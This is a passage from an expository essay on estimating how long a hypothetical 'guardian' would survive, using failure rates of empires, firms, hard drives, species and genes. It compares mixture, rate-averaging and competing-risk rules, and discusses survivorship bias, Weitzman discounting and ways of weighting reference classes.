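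The failure rate of 1 in 116,000 is calculated, not observed, and assumes that the two drives fail independently. A fire or software error affecting both would violate that assumption. If such an event happens once in 1,000 years, the annual hazard is about 1 in 1,000, and a third or fourth copy barely reduces it.

The hard drive record is evidence about hidden faults. Engineers say a machine has failed when it stops doing what it is supposed to do, even if it is still running, and this definition also suits a guardian. But no rival is trying to take over a hard drive's job, and a drive cannot reinterpret its instructions, so the record is not evidence about those risks.

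### The rates side by side

The table assumes a constant hazard throughout. A dagger marks figures that lie outside the range of the data or rest on a calculation.

| Class | Hazard per year | Half-life | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empires (41 cases) | 1 in 220 | 150 years | 63% | 1%† | practically 0† |
| Empires (168 cases) | 1 in 300 | 210 years | 71% | 3.5% | practically 0† |
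| Listed firms, any ending | 1 in 17 | 12 years | 0.3%† | practically 0† | practically 0† |
| Listed firms, bankruptcy and liquidation only | 1 in 215 | 150 years† | 63%† | 1%† | practically 0† |
| Hard drive | 1 in 67 | 46 years† | 22%† | practically 0† | practically 0† |
| Two copies on separate drives (calculated) | 1 in 116,000† | 80,000 years† | 99.9%† | 99%† | 0.02%† |
| Species, low end of the range | 1 in 1 million | 690,000 years | 99.99%† | 99.9%† | 37% |

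Species are the only class with an observed record close to a million years long. Their figures for 100 and 1,000 years have daggers because those periods are too short to resolve with fossils, which are rarely dated finely enough to show whether a species vanished within a particular century. The 1,000-year figure for the 41 empires has a dagger because only Elam lasted that long.

Rounding the failure rate for political orders to 1 in 1,000 would make the arithmetic easy, but it would understate the rate in the data by a factor of three to five.

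### Records that leave out the failures

Lists of the world's oldest companies or universities show that institutions can last a very long time, but like the class of surviving monasteries, they leave out the failures, so a hazard estimated from them can be far too low. Suppose people found 10,000 institutions in the same year, each with a hazard of 1 in 200 a year. After 1,000 years, about 67 remain. Someone who finds only those 67 would count 67,000 years of institutional life and no failures. The usual statistical rule for zero failures would then put the hazard below 1 in 22,000 a year with 95% confidence, which is more than 100 times too low.

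The remedy is to measure survival only from the date observation starts. If the same person wrote down the 67 names and came back a century later, about 26 of the institutions would be gone, and the true failure rate would be clear from those losses.

The same bias also affects serious data sets. Daepp and colleagues used a database in which almost no companies disappear in the first 20 years, and every company already present in 1950 lasted at least 19 years. They therefore reran the analysis from 1975 onwards, and the half-life changed by less than two years. Taagepera left out small entities, including any whose size multiplied by its duration fell below a threshold, so a state of 150,000 square kilometres is included if it lasted a century but not if it lasted 50 years. Arbesman took 19 of his 41 empires from that list, so the average lifetime he calculated is probably somewhat too long.

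Survivorship bias can also make the members of a class seem to grow sturdier with age. Among fossil marine animals, older genera (groups of related species) are more likely to survive an extinction event than younger ones, and biologists have proposed many mechanisms that could toughen a lineage over time. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, argue that the pattern can be explained without any toughening. If some genera are fragile from the start and others robust, the fragile ones die out first, leaving mostly robust ones. Similarly, a guardian that had survived for 500 years would not have become safer by surviving, but we would have more reason to think it had been robust all along.

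Richmond and Roehner made the opposite mistake with mature companies. They took 53 firms that were in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, when it began in 1984 but had left it by 2021, and looked up when each firm began and ended. The hazard rose with age, and they extrapolated to a maximum lifetime of 283 years. But a sample of only firms that have ended will always show a hazard that rises steeply near the age of its oldest member. The estimate left out the 47 companies still in the index, which could have been evidence against such a rise.

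Careful dating can also exclude long-lived states. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, which describes the database behind the study of ageing states, excluded 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. They include Elam, Venice and the Papal States, each of which lasted about a thousand years or more on the usual dates. Kemp also excluded some short-lived polities, so the overall effect is unclear, but a very old state is more likely than a young one to have a disputed beginning.

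### Endings that do not match

The rows of the table also use different definitions of an ending. Taagepera started an empire's duration when it first reached 80% of its largest stable area and stopped it when the area fell to half. On this measure the New Assyrian Empire lasted 80 years, although the same paper says it began around 900 BC and was destroyed by its enemies in 608 BC, nearly 300 years later. Ciliberti used conventional start and end dates, which probably partly explains why his average is longer. He also treated Rome and Byzantium as one empire of more than a thousand years, while Arbesman's list has them as two, with 400 and 350 years.

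The database that Kemp describes counts a state as ended when it collapses fully, when a new dynasty takes over, or when its political form changes, as when Rome went from republic to empire. CSER, the Cambridge research centre on existential risk that presents the data, also offers a stricter version in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Both versions are useful for estimating a guardian's risk of failure. The strict version is closer to a guardian being disabled, while a new dynasty in control of the same state is a fair analogue of a guardian that someone has turned to another purpose.

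The failure rate for imperial China depends heavily on whether we count rulers, ruling houses or the imperial office itself. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that emperors' reigns between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, which is a hazard of about 7% a year. Another study, which Kemp cites, counted 22 dynasties over practically the same period, or about one ending per century, which is about 1% a year. If we treat the imperial office as one institution, it ended once in some 2,130 years, which is about 0.05% a year.

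The failure rate for companies varies almost as widely, depending on which endings count. Bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8% of the endings that Daepp and colleagues recorded, so counting only those cuts the rate from 5.8% to about 0.46% a year, almost exactly the rate for Arbesman's empires. That is too low, because another 28% of endings have the cause "other", and some of those were surely failures. Adding them all gives 2.1% a year. Mergers should probably count too, since the absorbed company no longer decides anything, but a company that only leaves the stock market has not failed in any sense that matters for a guardian.

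Even after such corrections, the classes' failure rates remain far apart. Recounting can change a rate by a factor of 10 for companies and 150 for China, but the hazard for empires is more than 3,000 times that for species. None of the rows measures how long something keeps serving its original purpose. The nearest substitute is a change of ruler, which misses cases where the purpose faded while the same people stayed in charge. The rates for states and firms therefore probably understate how often they drift from their purpose, which is the failure a guardian's makers would fear most.

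## Three ways to combine the rates, and how far apart they end

Three classes are enough to show how much the estimate depends on the rule for combining them. Arbesman's empires have an annual hazard of about 1 in 220, and the shortest-lived species have one of about 1 in 1 million. The most durable class is the genes that organisms have copied almost unchanged for over a billion years, with an annual hazard of 1 in 1 billion. The gene figure is a round number rather than a measurement, because nobody has counted the genes that disappeared over the same period. For illustration, suppose an estimator gives empires a weight of 0.70, species 0.25 and genes 0.05.

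The same three failure rates can call for different arithmetic, as these examples with light bulbs show. One person buys an unlabeled bulb that came from one of three factories. Another keeps moving one bulb between three sockets, one of which burns bulbs out quickly. A third has a string of three Christmas lights that goes dark when any one bulb fails.

### Mixture: one class is right, and we don't know which

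The buyer of the unlabelled bulb should work out the chance of survival for each factory, then average those chances, weighting each by the probability that the bulb came from that factory. The same average for the guardian is called a mixture:

$$S(t) = w_1 e^{-h_1 t} + w_2 e^{-h_2 t} + w_3 e^{-h_3 t}$$

Here $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the hazard rates of the classes, and the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ sum to one. The rule fits when the guardian has the hazard rate of one of the classes for as long as it exists, and the weights express our uncertainty about which class that is.

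The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 1.06% at the empires' rate, 99.9% at the species' rate and almost exactly 100% at the genes' rate. The mixture is 0.70 × 1.06% + 0.25 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 31%, and nearly all of that comes from species and genes.

Statisticians call the same operation linear pooling when they use it to combine experts' opinions. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey of pooling methods, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, that linear pooling is equivalent to averaging over models, with each weight equal to the probability that its model is the right one.

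### Rate averaging: from pooled opinions or changing conditions

The owner who moves one bulb between sockets should average the rates themselves, weighting each by the share of time the bulb spends in that socket:

$$H = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + w_3 h_3, \qquad S(t) = e^{-Ht}$$

With the example's numbers, *H* is 0.00318 a year, or about 1 in 314, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 4%. Almost all of *H* comes from empires. Species add less than one part in 10,000, and genes add even less.

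People who average rates often treat each class as an expert and combine the experts' opinions by geometric pooling. They raise the probability that each expert gives to an outcome to the power of that expert's weight, multiply the results, and rescale so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. Few of them are thinking of a guardian whose nature changes from year to year.

When the opinions are exponential lifetime distributions, rate averaging follows in a few lines. An expert who believes in a constant hazard $h_i$ gives the time of failure the probability density $h_i e^{-h_i t}$. The weighted product over the experts is

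$$\prod_i \left(h_i e^{-h_i t}\right)^{w_i} = \left(\prod_i h_i^{w_i}\right) e^{-(w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + w_3 h_3)t}$$

The bracket on the right does not depend on *t*, so rescaling replaces it with *H*, the constant that makes the total probability one. The pooled density is therefore $He^{-Ht}$, an exponential distribution with the averaged hazard. In *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions*, de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2015) found the same pattern for beta distributions, which statisticians often use to describe an unknown proportion. Pooling several beta distributions geometrically gives another beta distribution, whose two parameters are weighted averages of the original parameters.

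### Adding causes: every class is a way to fail

The string of lights stays on only if every bulb does, so its owner should multiply the three chances of survival. With constant hazards this is the same as adding the rates:

$$S(t) = e^{-h_1 t} \times e^{-h_2 t} \times e^{-h_3 t} = e^{-(h_1 + h_2 + h_3)t}$$

Adding the rates makes sense if the guardian faces three dangers at once: rivals could overthrow it at the rate at which empires fell, a natural disaster could destroy it at the rate at which species die out, and its instructions could decay through copying at the rate at which genes change. The rates add up to slightly more than 1 in 220 a year, which gives the guardian a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

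This rule has no weights, because the danger of overthrow doesn't shrink when a guardian could also fail in other ways. The total hazard is never lower than the largest single hazard, so adding another cause of failure can only shorten the guardian's expected life.

Engineers use the same rule for machines in which every part has to work. According to the US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter on reliability, the parts' failure rates add up whatever distributions the parts follow, so the hazards don't have to be constant. ReliaSoft's *Competing Failure Modes Analysis*, a guide to reliability software, adds the condition that the ways of failing must be independent. Suppose overthrow and destruction each happen at 1 in 1,000 a year, but half of the destruction comes in wars that also overthrow the guardian. The total is then 1.5 in 1,000, but adding the rates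 gives 2 in 1,000 because it counts those wars twice. Double counting hardly matters in the running example, since empires account for almost the whole sum.

### The results side by side

| Years | Mixture | Rate averaging | Adding causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 73% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 30% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 million | 14% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
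| 10 million | 5% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 100 million | 4.5% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The choice of rule makes little difference over the first century, so someone planning for the next few generations could use any of the three. The time by which the guardian has a 50% chance of having failed is also similar, at 276 years by mixture, 218 by rate averaging and 152 by adding causes.

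The average lifetime is 314 years by rate averaging, 220 by adding causes and about 50 million by mixture. The mixture's average is so long because it includes a 5% chance that the average lifetime is a billion years, which alone contributes 50 million years. A guardian with an "expected lifetime of 50 million years" may therefore be more likely than not to fail within three centuries.

### Why the mixture's hazard falls

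In the mixture, each class has a constant hazard, but the guardian's overall hazard falls steeply with time. If 700 of 1,000 guardians are as fragile as empires, 250 as durable as species and 50 as durable as genes, then after 1,000 years about 7 of the fragile ones are left, along with practically all of the other 300. As with the fossil genera, the fragile ones fail first, so a randomly chosen survivor is much less likely to fail in the next year than a randomly chosen guardian was at the start.

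| Age in years | Empire-like share | Species-like share | Gene-like share | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1 in 314 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 81% | 16% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 83% | 17% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 65% | 35% | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 10 million | practically 0 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 1 in 810 million |

The mixture and rate averaging both start with a hazard of 1 in 314, the hazard of a new guardian of unknown type. Rate averaging in effect keeps that hazard fixed forever.

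*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes how the statistician Frank Proschan found a falling hazard of this kind in the failures of air conditioners on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. No single plane's record showed a significant trend. But when he combined the times between failures for all the planes, the failure rate appeared to decrease, and a test of the hypothesis that every plane had the same constant rate gave a p-value of 0.007. He concluded that each plane had its own constant rate, though someone who saw only the combined data might have thought that air conditioners improve with use.

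The hazard of a mixture can fall even if one of its components wears out. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) studies a mixture of a constant hazard and one that rises with age, in which the combined hazard always falls at first but eventually rises. So it matters less for the guardian whether states wear out with age, which is still unsettled. If the mixture uses the earlier figure for ageing states, a 1 in 3,300 chance of lasting 1,000 years, the guardian's own chance of lasting that long falls only from 31% to 30%.

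### Weitzman's argument about discounting

Economists use the same mathematics to value a distant benefit or loss today. They usually multiply the future sum by a discount factor, $e^{-rt}$, which is the survival formula with the interest rate *r* in place of the hazard rate. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) argues that when nobody knows which interest rate will apply in the distant future, we should average the discount factors rather than the rates.

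Suppose the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% forever. A loss of a million dollars in 200 years is equivalent to losing about 135,000 dollars today at 1%, and less than one dollar at 7%. The average of these two values is about 68,000 dollars, which is what a single rate of 1.35% would give. Using the average interest rate of 4% would give 335 dollars, about 200 times less.

In Weitzman's proof, the effective interest rate at time *t* is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor. The weight of a high rate relative to the lowest one shrinks by a factor of $e^{-(r_{high} - r_{low})t}$, so the effective rate approaches the lowest rate. In the guardian example, the weight of empires relative to species starts at 2.8 and falls to 0.03 after 1,000 years. Weitzman also showed that when the possible rates are constant, the effective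 rate falls at a speed equal to their weighted variance, so it keeps falling as long as more than one rate has any weight.

Weitzman's argument has affected policy. The UK and France now use discount rates that decline with time, and Freeman, Groom and Pizer considered whether the US government should do the same. The averaging is easier to justify for a guardian than in economics. Weitzman had to assume that the investment is small relative to the world economy and that its uncertainty is unrelated to how the world turns out. Averaging survival probabilities requires only the rules of probability, provided that one of the classes describes the guardian permanently.

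Weitzman's result depends on uncertainty that persists, a requirement that *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) makes explicit. The effective rate falls a long way if interest rates drift away and don't return, but much less if they keep returning to a known average. Two centuries of US interest rates were not enough to determine which of these models was right.

The equivalent question for the guardian is whether its type can change. Suppose its type is redrawn at random at the start of every century, with the same weights each time, making it as fragile as an empire, a species or a gene for the next 100 years. Its chance of surviving one century is 74%, and its chance of surviving ten in a row is 5%, which is close to the 4% from rate averaging and far from the mixture's 31%. Even rare changes can greatly reduce long-run survival. A guardian as fragile as a species has a 37% chance of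 lasting a million years, but practically no chance if each year it also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently becoming as fragile as an empire. The mixture therefore relies on the strong assumption that a durable guardian stays durable.

### The far future depends on the most durable class

Genes start with a fifth of the weight, but after about 1.6 million years they contribute more to the mixture than species do. By 10 million years they contribute practically all of it, so from then on the chance of survival is practically the gene class's weight multiplied by the chance of surviving at the genes' rate.

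Moving 0.05 of weight from empires to genes changes the weights to 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The chance of lasting 1,000 years rises from 31% to 36%, and the chance of lasting a million years from 14% to 19%. The chance of lasting 100 million years doubles, from 4.5% to 9%. If empires lasted twice as long as historians think, the million-year figure would not change. Better records of empires would therefore add almost nothing to an estimate for the very long run, and an estimator's time would be better spent on whether the guardian could be as durable as a gene.

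Adding a class with no hazard has an even larger effect. If 1% of the weight goes to the hypothesis that the guardian never fails, the chance of survival never drops below 1%, however long the period. Weitzman's theorem has the same feature because it allows the lowest interest rate to be zero. Giving that hypothesis no weight is a strong claim, since it means being certain that no guardian could be that durable, even though including it can look like cheating because a class for which nobody has data then fixes the answer.

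Spreading belief smoothly over possible hazards, without naming any classes, gives a different long-run answer. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* reports a result of this kind, which Sozou derived to explain why animals and people discount later rewards the way they do. If the hazard is constant but unknown, and belief about it follows an exponential distribution with mean *k*, the chance of surviving to time *t* is $1/(1 + kt)$. Setting *k* to the example's average hazard of 1 in 314 gives a 24% chance of lasting 1,000 years, not far from the mixture's 31%. For a million years it gives 0.03%, while the mixture gives 14%, over 400 times as much. The average hazard is the same in both estimators, and they differ only in the probability assigned to extremely low hazards.

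### The debate over pooling forecasts

Forecasters face a similar choice when several people give different probabilities for the same event. Arithmetic pooling averages the probabilities. Geometric pooling usually takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If one expert says 10% and another 1%, the arithmetic pool is 5.5% and the geometric pool is 3.2%. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* states that no pooling method is universally accepted and that different methods can give very different results.

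Supporters of geometric pooling argue that an average of probabilities is barely affected by how small a low estimate is. Suppose one expert says 20% and another says 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic pool is about 10%, and it stays there if the second expert lowers the estimate to 1 in 100,000. The geometric pool falls from 1.6% to 0.16%. If the second expert has good reasons for being so confident, the arithmetic pool barely reflects them.

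Suppose two detectives are considering three suspects. One gives Adams a 0.02% chance of being guilty and splits the rest evenly between Brown and Clark. The other gives Brown 0.02% and splits the rest evenly between Adams and Clark. An arithmetic pool gives Clark 50%, while a geometric pool gives him 96%, which is much closer to what the detectives would conclude if they shared their evidence.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that geometric pooling has performed very well on real-world forecasts, typically better than arithmetic pooling, and suggests that this may be because it gives more weight to low probabilities. It also acknowledges that simple averages often beat more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit past data too closely.

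The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite case using someone who knows nothing about a subject, hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and cannot tell whom to trust. If one of the two experts is right and each is equally likely to be, the chance of the event is 5.5%. No such reasoning leads to the geometric pool of 3.2%.

Critics also object that geometric pooling lets one near-zero estimate veto all the others. If one expert gives an outcome a probability of zero, the pooled probability is zero, even if a hundred others consider the outcome nearly certain. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which treats a group of agents as one combined agent, instead criticizes linear pooling because no member can block an outcome it finds undesirable. A veto may be sensible when the probabilities represent what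 the members want, but it is much harder to defend when they represent what somebody believes will happen.

The veto is extreme for the guardian. Suppose an estimator gives 99% of the weight to genes and 1% to empires. The mixture gives the guardian a 99% chance of lasting a million years. Rate averaging gives a hazard of about 1 in 22,000 a year, which makes the chance of lasting that long practically zero, despite the 99% belief that the guardian is not like an empire.

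*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also describes two tests of consistency, and each method fails a different one. When new data arrive that all the experts interpret in the same way, geometric pooling gives the same result whether one updates the experts' probabilities before or after pooling them, but arithmetic pooling with fixed weights does not. Arithmetic pooling gives the same result whether one combines outcomes before or after pooling, but geometric pooling does not. No formula passes both tests, though some statisticians doubt that a pooled opinion needs to behave like one person's beliefs.

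The second inconsistency appears in the running example. Pooling the three lifetime distributions geometrically gives a 4% chance that the guardian lasts 1,000 years. Someone could instead take each class's probability that the guardian lasts 1,000 years (1.06%, 99.9% and 99.9999%) and pool the odds geometrically with the same weights, which gives 32%. The two geometric results differ by a factor of eight, whereas the mixture gives 31% either way.

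The test that geometric pooling passes is a weaker reason to use it when we are uncertain which class is right. A guardian that has lasted 100,000 years is very unlikely to be as fragile as an empire, but rate averaging with the same weights still gives it a hazard of 1 in 314. A mixture gives the empire hypothesis almost no weight by then, because the guardian's survival changes the weights.

Much of the disagreement arises because people want to combine different things. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) reports Dietrich and List's finding that geometric pooling suits opinions drawn from shared information, while a related method, multiplicative pooling, suits opinions drawn from private information. Both methods combine opinions about the question at hand, whereas a reference class gives a rate that, in Hájek's terms, is conditional on the guardian failing as members of that class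 do. A weighted average over such conditions is a mixture. Geometric pooling may still be a good way to combine several people's estimates after each person has considered every class.

### Using more than one rule in the same estimate

The mixture and adding causes answer different questions, so a careful estimate may need both. Suppose natural disasters threaten every guardian at the species' rate, and copying errors threaten every guardian at the genes' rate. The only uncertainty is whether the guardian will have rivals. With probability 0.7 it has them and they overthrow it at the empires' rate, and with probability 0.3 it has none. The chance of survival is then

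$$S(t) = \left(0.7e^{-t/220} + 0.3\right) \times e^{-t/1{,}000{,}000} \times e^{-t/1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

At 1,000 years this method gives a 31% chance of survival, the same as the simple mixture. At a million years it gives 11%, compared with 14% for the simple mixture, and at 10 million years about 1 in 74,000, compared with 5%. The simple mixture leaves a 5% chance that the guardian is as durable as a gene in every respect, including against asteroids. This method exposes every guardian to asteroids, so confidence in its other strengths cannot keep the 10-million-year estimate near 5%.

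This also partly answers the worry that the most optimistic class determines the result of a mixture. A danger that no guardian could avoid should enter the formula as a factor that multiplies every class's survival probability. Giving it a separate class with a weight of, say, 20% would imply that the other 80% of guardians are immune to it.

### Telling which rule an estimate used

Published estimates of long-run risk often give a single figure without naming the rule used to combine the rates. An author who mentions credence in different scenarios probably used a mixture, while "average annual risk" suggests rate averaging and "total risk from all sources" suggests adding causes. But authors use these phrases loosely, so the arithmetic is a better guide.

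When an estimate gives survival probabilities for two periods, converting each probability *S* into a constant hazard, $-\ln S / t$, helps show how the author combined the rates. The mixture's 31% survival at 1,000 years corresponds to a hazard of about 1 in 850 per year, and its 14% at a million years to about 1 in 510,000. A drop this large suggests that the author used a mixture or assumed that guardians get safer with age. If the two hazards are equal, the author averaged the rates, added them or relied on a single class.

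Given an estimate for only one period, a reader who knows the rates and weights can often rule out some of the methods. A mixture's survival probability is never lower than any class's weight multiplied by that class's chance of survival, so a million-year survival estimate below 5% could not come from a mixture with the weights used here. Rate averaging always gives a hazard between the lowest and highest class rates. A hazard higher than that of the most fragile class must come from adding several causes of failure together.

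Two other averages also turn up, and neither fits any of the situations above. Someone may average the lifetimes of the classes, get 50 million years, and treat 1 in 50 million as the guardian's constant annual hazard. That gives a 98% chance of lasting a million years, even though the same weights give the guardian a 70% chance of being as fragile as an empire. Someone else may average the rates on a logarithmic scale because they differ by orders of magnitude. That gives an annual hazard of 1 in 3,900, with a 77% chance of lasting 1,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. If an author has published neither the weights nor the class rates, it is most useful to ask for the same estimate over a period a thousand times longer.

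## Setting the weights

The weights in the running example, 0.70 for empires, 0.25 for species and 0.05 for genes, only illustrate the arithmetic. A real estimate needs defensible weights. In a mixture, each weight is the probability that the guardian fails at that class's rate. Estimators can choose weights by several procedures, which all require some judgement but differ in how much they require and in whether evidence could show that judgement to be wrong.

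### Equal weights

The simplest procedure gives every class the same weight. With a weight of one third each on empires, species and genes, the guardian has a 67% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 46% chance of lasting a million, compared with 31% and 14% in the running example.

Equal weights ignore what an estimator knows about the guardian, for example that it will hold power over people, as empires did and genes never have. The usual defence of equal weights is that people who can't tell several possibilities apart should treat them as equally likely. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, accept this for a coin toss but not for a parked car. An owner who put the chance of theft at 50%, because thieves will either steal the car or leave it alone, would be ignoring most of what he knows about cars and thieves.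 Simple averages have a good record in pooling forecasts, but that doesn't justify equal weights here, because reference classes are not forecasts of the same event.

Under equal weighting, the estimator chooses only which classes to include. That choice can change the result a lot, as the optimist showed by splitting species into mammals, molluscs and flowering plants. Evidence about guardians can't correct the weights, because the rule doesn't use it. Equal weights are still a useful comparison, since anyone whose own weights are far from equal should be able to explain why.

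### Scoring each class for relevance and data

Forecasters often score each class on how closely it resembles the case and how much data it has, then divide each score by the total to get the class's weight. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a memoir that topped the bestseller list last week will be in the top three next week. Of 15 earlier books in the top three, five were still there a week later. Two books had almost the same history as the memoir, and one of them stayed. The larger class has more data and the smaller one is a closer match, so both deserve some weight.

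An estimator who gives empires 6 out of 10, species 3 and genes 1 gets weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With these weights, the guardian has a 41% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 21% chance of lasting a million.

A more careful version treats each class's rate as a noisy estimate of the rate that applies to the case. The noise comes partly from the mismatch between the class and the case, and partly from the small number of members in the class. Each source of noise has a variance (the square of its typical error), and the class's weight is one divided by the sum of the two variances. The book forecaster might guess that mismatch typically puts the larger class off by 10 percentage points and the smaller, more similar class off by 7. Adding sampling error brings the variances to about 0.026 and 0.255, so the larger class gets about ten times the weight of the smaller one.

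Sampling error hardly affects how much weight empires should get in estimating a guardian's hazard. Arbesman's 41 empires let us estimate the average hazard of empires to within about 16%, and Ciliberti's 168 to within about 8%, but a guardian's hazard could easily differ from an empire's by a factor of 100. The weight therefore depends almost entirely on a guess about how different a guardian is from an empire, and finding more empires would barely change it.

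This version can also give different results from the mixture. Suppose the estimator guesses typical errors of a factor of 100 for empires, 1,000 for species and 10,000 for genes, which gives weights of 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. Averaging the logarithms of the rates with these weights gives a hazard of 1 in 19,000 a year, give or take a factor of about 34. The guardian then has a 74% chance of lasting 1,000 years and an 11% chance of lasting a million. A mixture with the same weights gives 42% and 24%. Averaging the logarithms suits someone who thinks the guardian's true hazard lies between those of the classes, while the mixture suits someone who thinks it matches one of them.

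The book forecaster learns within a week how good her guess was, and after a few dozen books she can correct her assumed error size. Nobody can correct the factor of 100 this way until guardians have a track record of their own.

### Similarity-weighted frequencies

An estimator can also weight individual cases instead of whole classes. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, start with a physician who has to tell a patient the likely results of a treatment. Few of her past patients, or none, match this one in age, gender and heart condition. She therefore uses all of them, but counts the similar ones more:

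$$P(\text{outcome}) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\, y_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is the similarity of past case *j* to the new one, and $y_j$ is 1 if the outcome happened in that case and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the frequency across all past cases if they are all equally similar to the new one, and the frequency in the narrowest class if only exact matches count.

Billot and colleagues derive the formula from two axioms. The first is that the order of the cases in the database makes no difference. The second is that a forecaster's probabilities from two databases combined lie somewhere between her probabilities from each one alone. They prove that, under a minor extra condition, anyone who follows both axioms forms beliefs as if she had given every case a similarity score and taken a weighted average. Wang (2019), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies: A Comment*, extended the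 proof to databases in which several cases would each lead to the same beliefs. That is normal here, since a forecaster would form much the same beliefs from one collapsed empire as from another. The proof needs at least three possible outcomes, and a guardian has four: it lasts, or something destroys it, disables it or changes its purpose.

This method ties the weight of a class to the number of its cases. Suppose the database holds 41 empires, 4,100 fossil species and 500 genes. If every case is equally similar to the guardian, empires get less than 1% of the weight and species get 88%. To get back to weights of 0.70 for empires, 0.25 for species and 0.05 for genes, the estimator would have to rate one empire 280 times as similar to the guardian as one species, and about 170 times as similar as one gene. Few people have intuitions about numbers like these, and the numbers would have to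 change whenever palaeontologists described more fossil species.

The second axiom favours a mixture over merging the records into one rate. Suppose one record shows 1,000 failures in 100,000 years and another shows a single failure in a million years. At the first rate, the chance that something fails between its 1,000th and 2,000th year is about 0.005%, because hardly anything survives to its 1,000th year. At the second rate, it is about 0.1%. A mixture of the two forecasts always lies between these figures, but merging the records into a single rate gives 24%. Billot and colleagues note that the axiom is likely to fail in a similar case, when someone uses data to estimate a coin's bias and then predicts several tosses. The axiom therefore suits an estimator who thinks the two records describe different kinds of things, but not one who thinks they are two samples of the same kind.

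The axioms do not determine the similarity scores. Gilboa and colleagues propose estimating them from data, by choosing the scores that make the formula best fit the recorded outcomes. An estimator could use this method to learn whether a state's size or its form of government matters more when she uses one state's record to predict another's. But she could not use it to learn how well a state's record predicts a guardian's, because no case in the data is a guardian.

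Gilboa and colleagues don't recommend their method even for the easier problem of estimating the probability of a war in the Middle East within a year. An investor making that estimate has to decide what counts as one case, how far back to look and which differences matter. If he takes every difference into account, he has no past cases left. Past wars also influence later ones, so the cases aren't independent. Gilboa and colleagues know of no intuitive method for assigning an objective probability to such an event.

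The formula also gives zero probability to any outcome that is missing from the database. Billot and colleagues think this may be acceptable when the database is large. For a guardian, the formula would rule out every kind of failure that has no precedent.

### Treating the classes as a sample

A hierarchical model treats the classes as draws from a wider population of things that fail, and the guardian as one more draw. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) describes a similar ideal for combining statistical models, a larger model that includes each of them as a special case. It adds that building such a model can take a lot of conceptual and computational effort, so simpler tools are worth considering.

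The annual hazards of empires, species and genes are about 10^−2.3, 10^−6 and 10^−9. The exponents have a mean of −5.8 and a standard deviation of 3.3. If the exponents in the wider population follow a bell curve, the guardian's hazard has a median of 1 in 600,000 a year and a 90% chance of lying between 1 in 2 and 1 in 180 billion. Averaging survival over the curve gives the guardian a 77% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 44% chance of lasting a million.

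The estimator no longer sets any weights by hand, but the choice of classes now determines the curve's middle and width. Replacing genes with hard drives, which fail at a rate of 1 in 67 a year, moves the median hazard to about 1 in 2,400 a year and cuts the chance of surviving a million years from 44% to 11%. Adding more classes would make the result more stable if they were a fair sample of some population, but estimators pick the classes they find instructive.

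The model also assumes that the guardian is an ordinary member of the population. That assumption is reasonable for a new hospital among hospitals, and it can be checked within the hospital's first few years. For a guardian, the assumption is exactly what is disputed, and the model provides no way to test it before a guardian exists.

### Averaging models or combining them

Bayesian model averaging starts with prior weights and updates them on evidence. After each observation, the estimator multiplies each class's weight by the probability of that observation under the class, then rescales the weights to sum to one. In the running example, a century without failure lowers the weight of empires only from 70% to 60%, and even 10,000 years without failure hardly change the ratio of the species weight to the gene weight. Before the first guardian exists, there are no observations, so the weights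 are whatever the estimator chose.

The method also assumes that exactly one of the models is right. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, called it "soft model selection" because its weights reflect uncertainty about which model is correct and don't account for the possibility that a blend might be better than any of them.

Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, measured how much accuracy this loses. They trained ten decision trees (programs that classify cases by a series of simple tests) on each of 50 data sets and combined the trees' predictions in several ways. Bayesian model averaging had a mean accuracy of 81.64%, worse than a single tree's 82.37%. A method that put weights on whole blends of the ten trees, instead of on individual trees, reached 83.93%. The evidence for this method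 is moderate, because its lead was statistically significant against only two of the four methods they compared it with.

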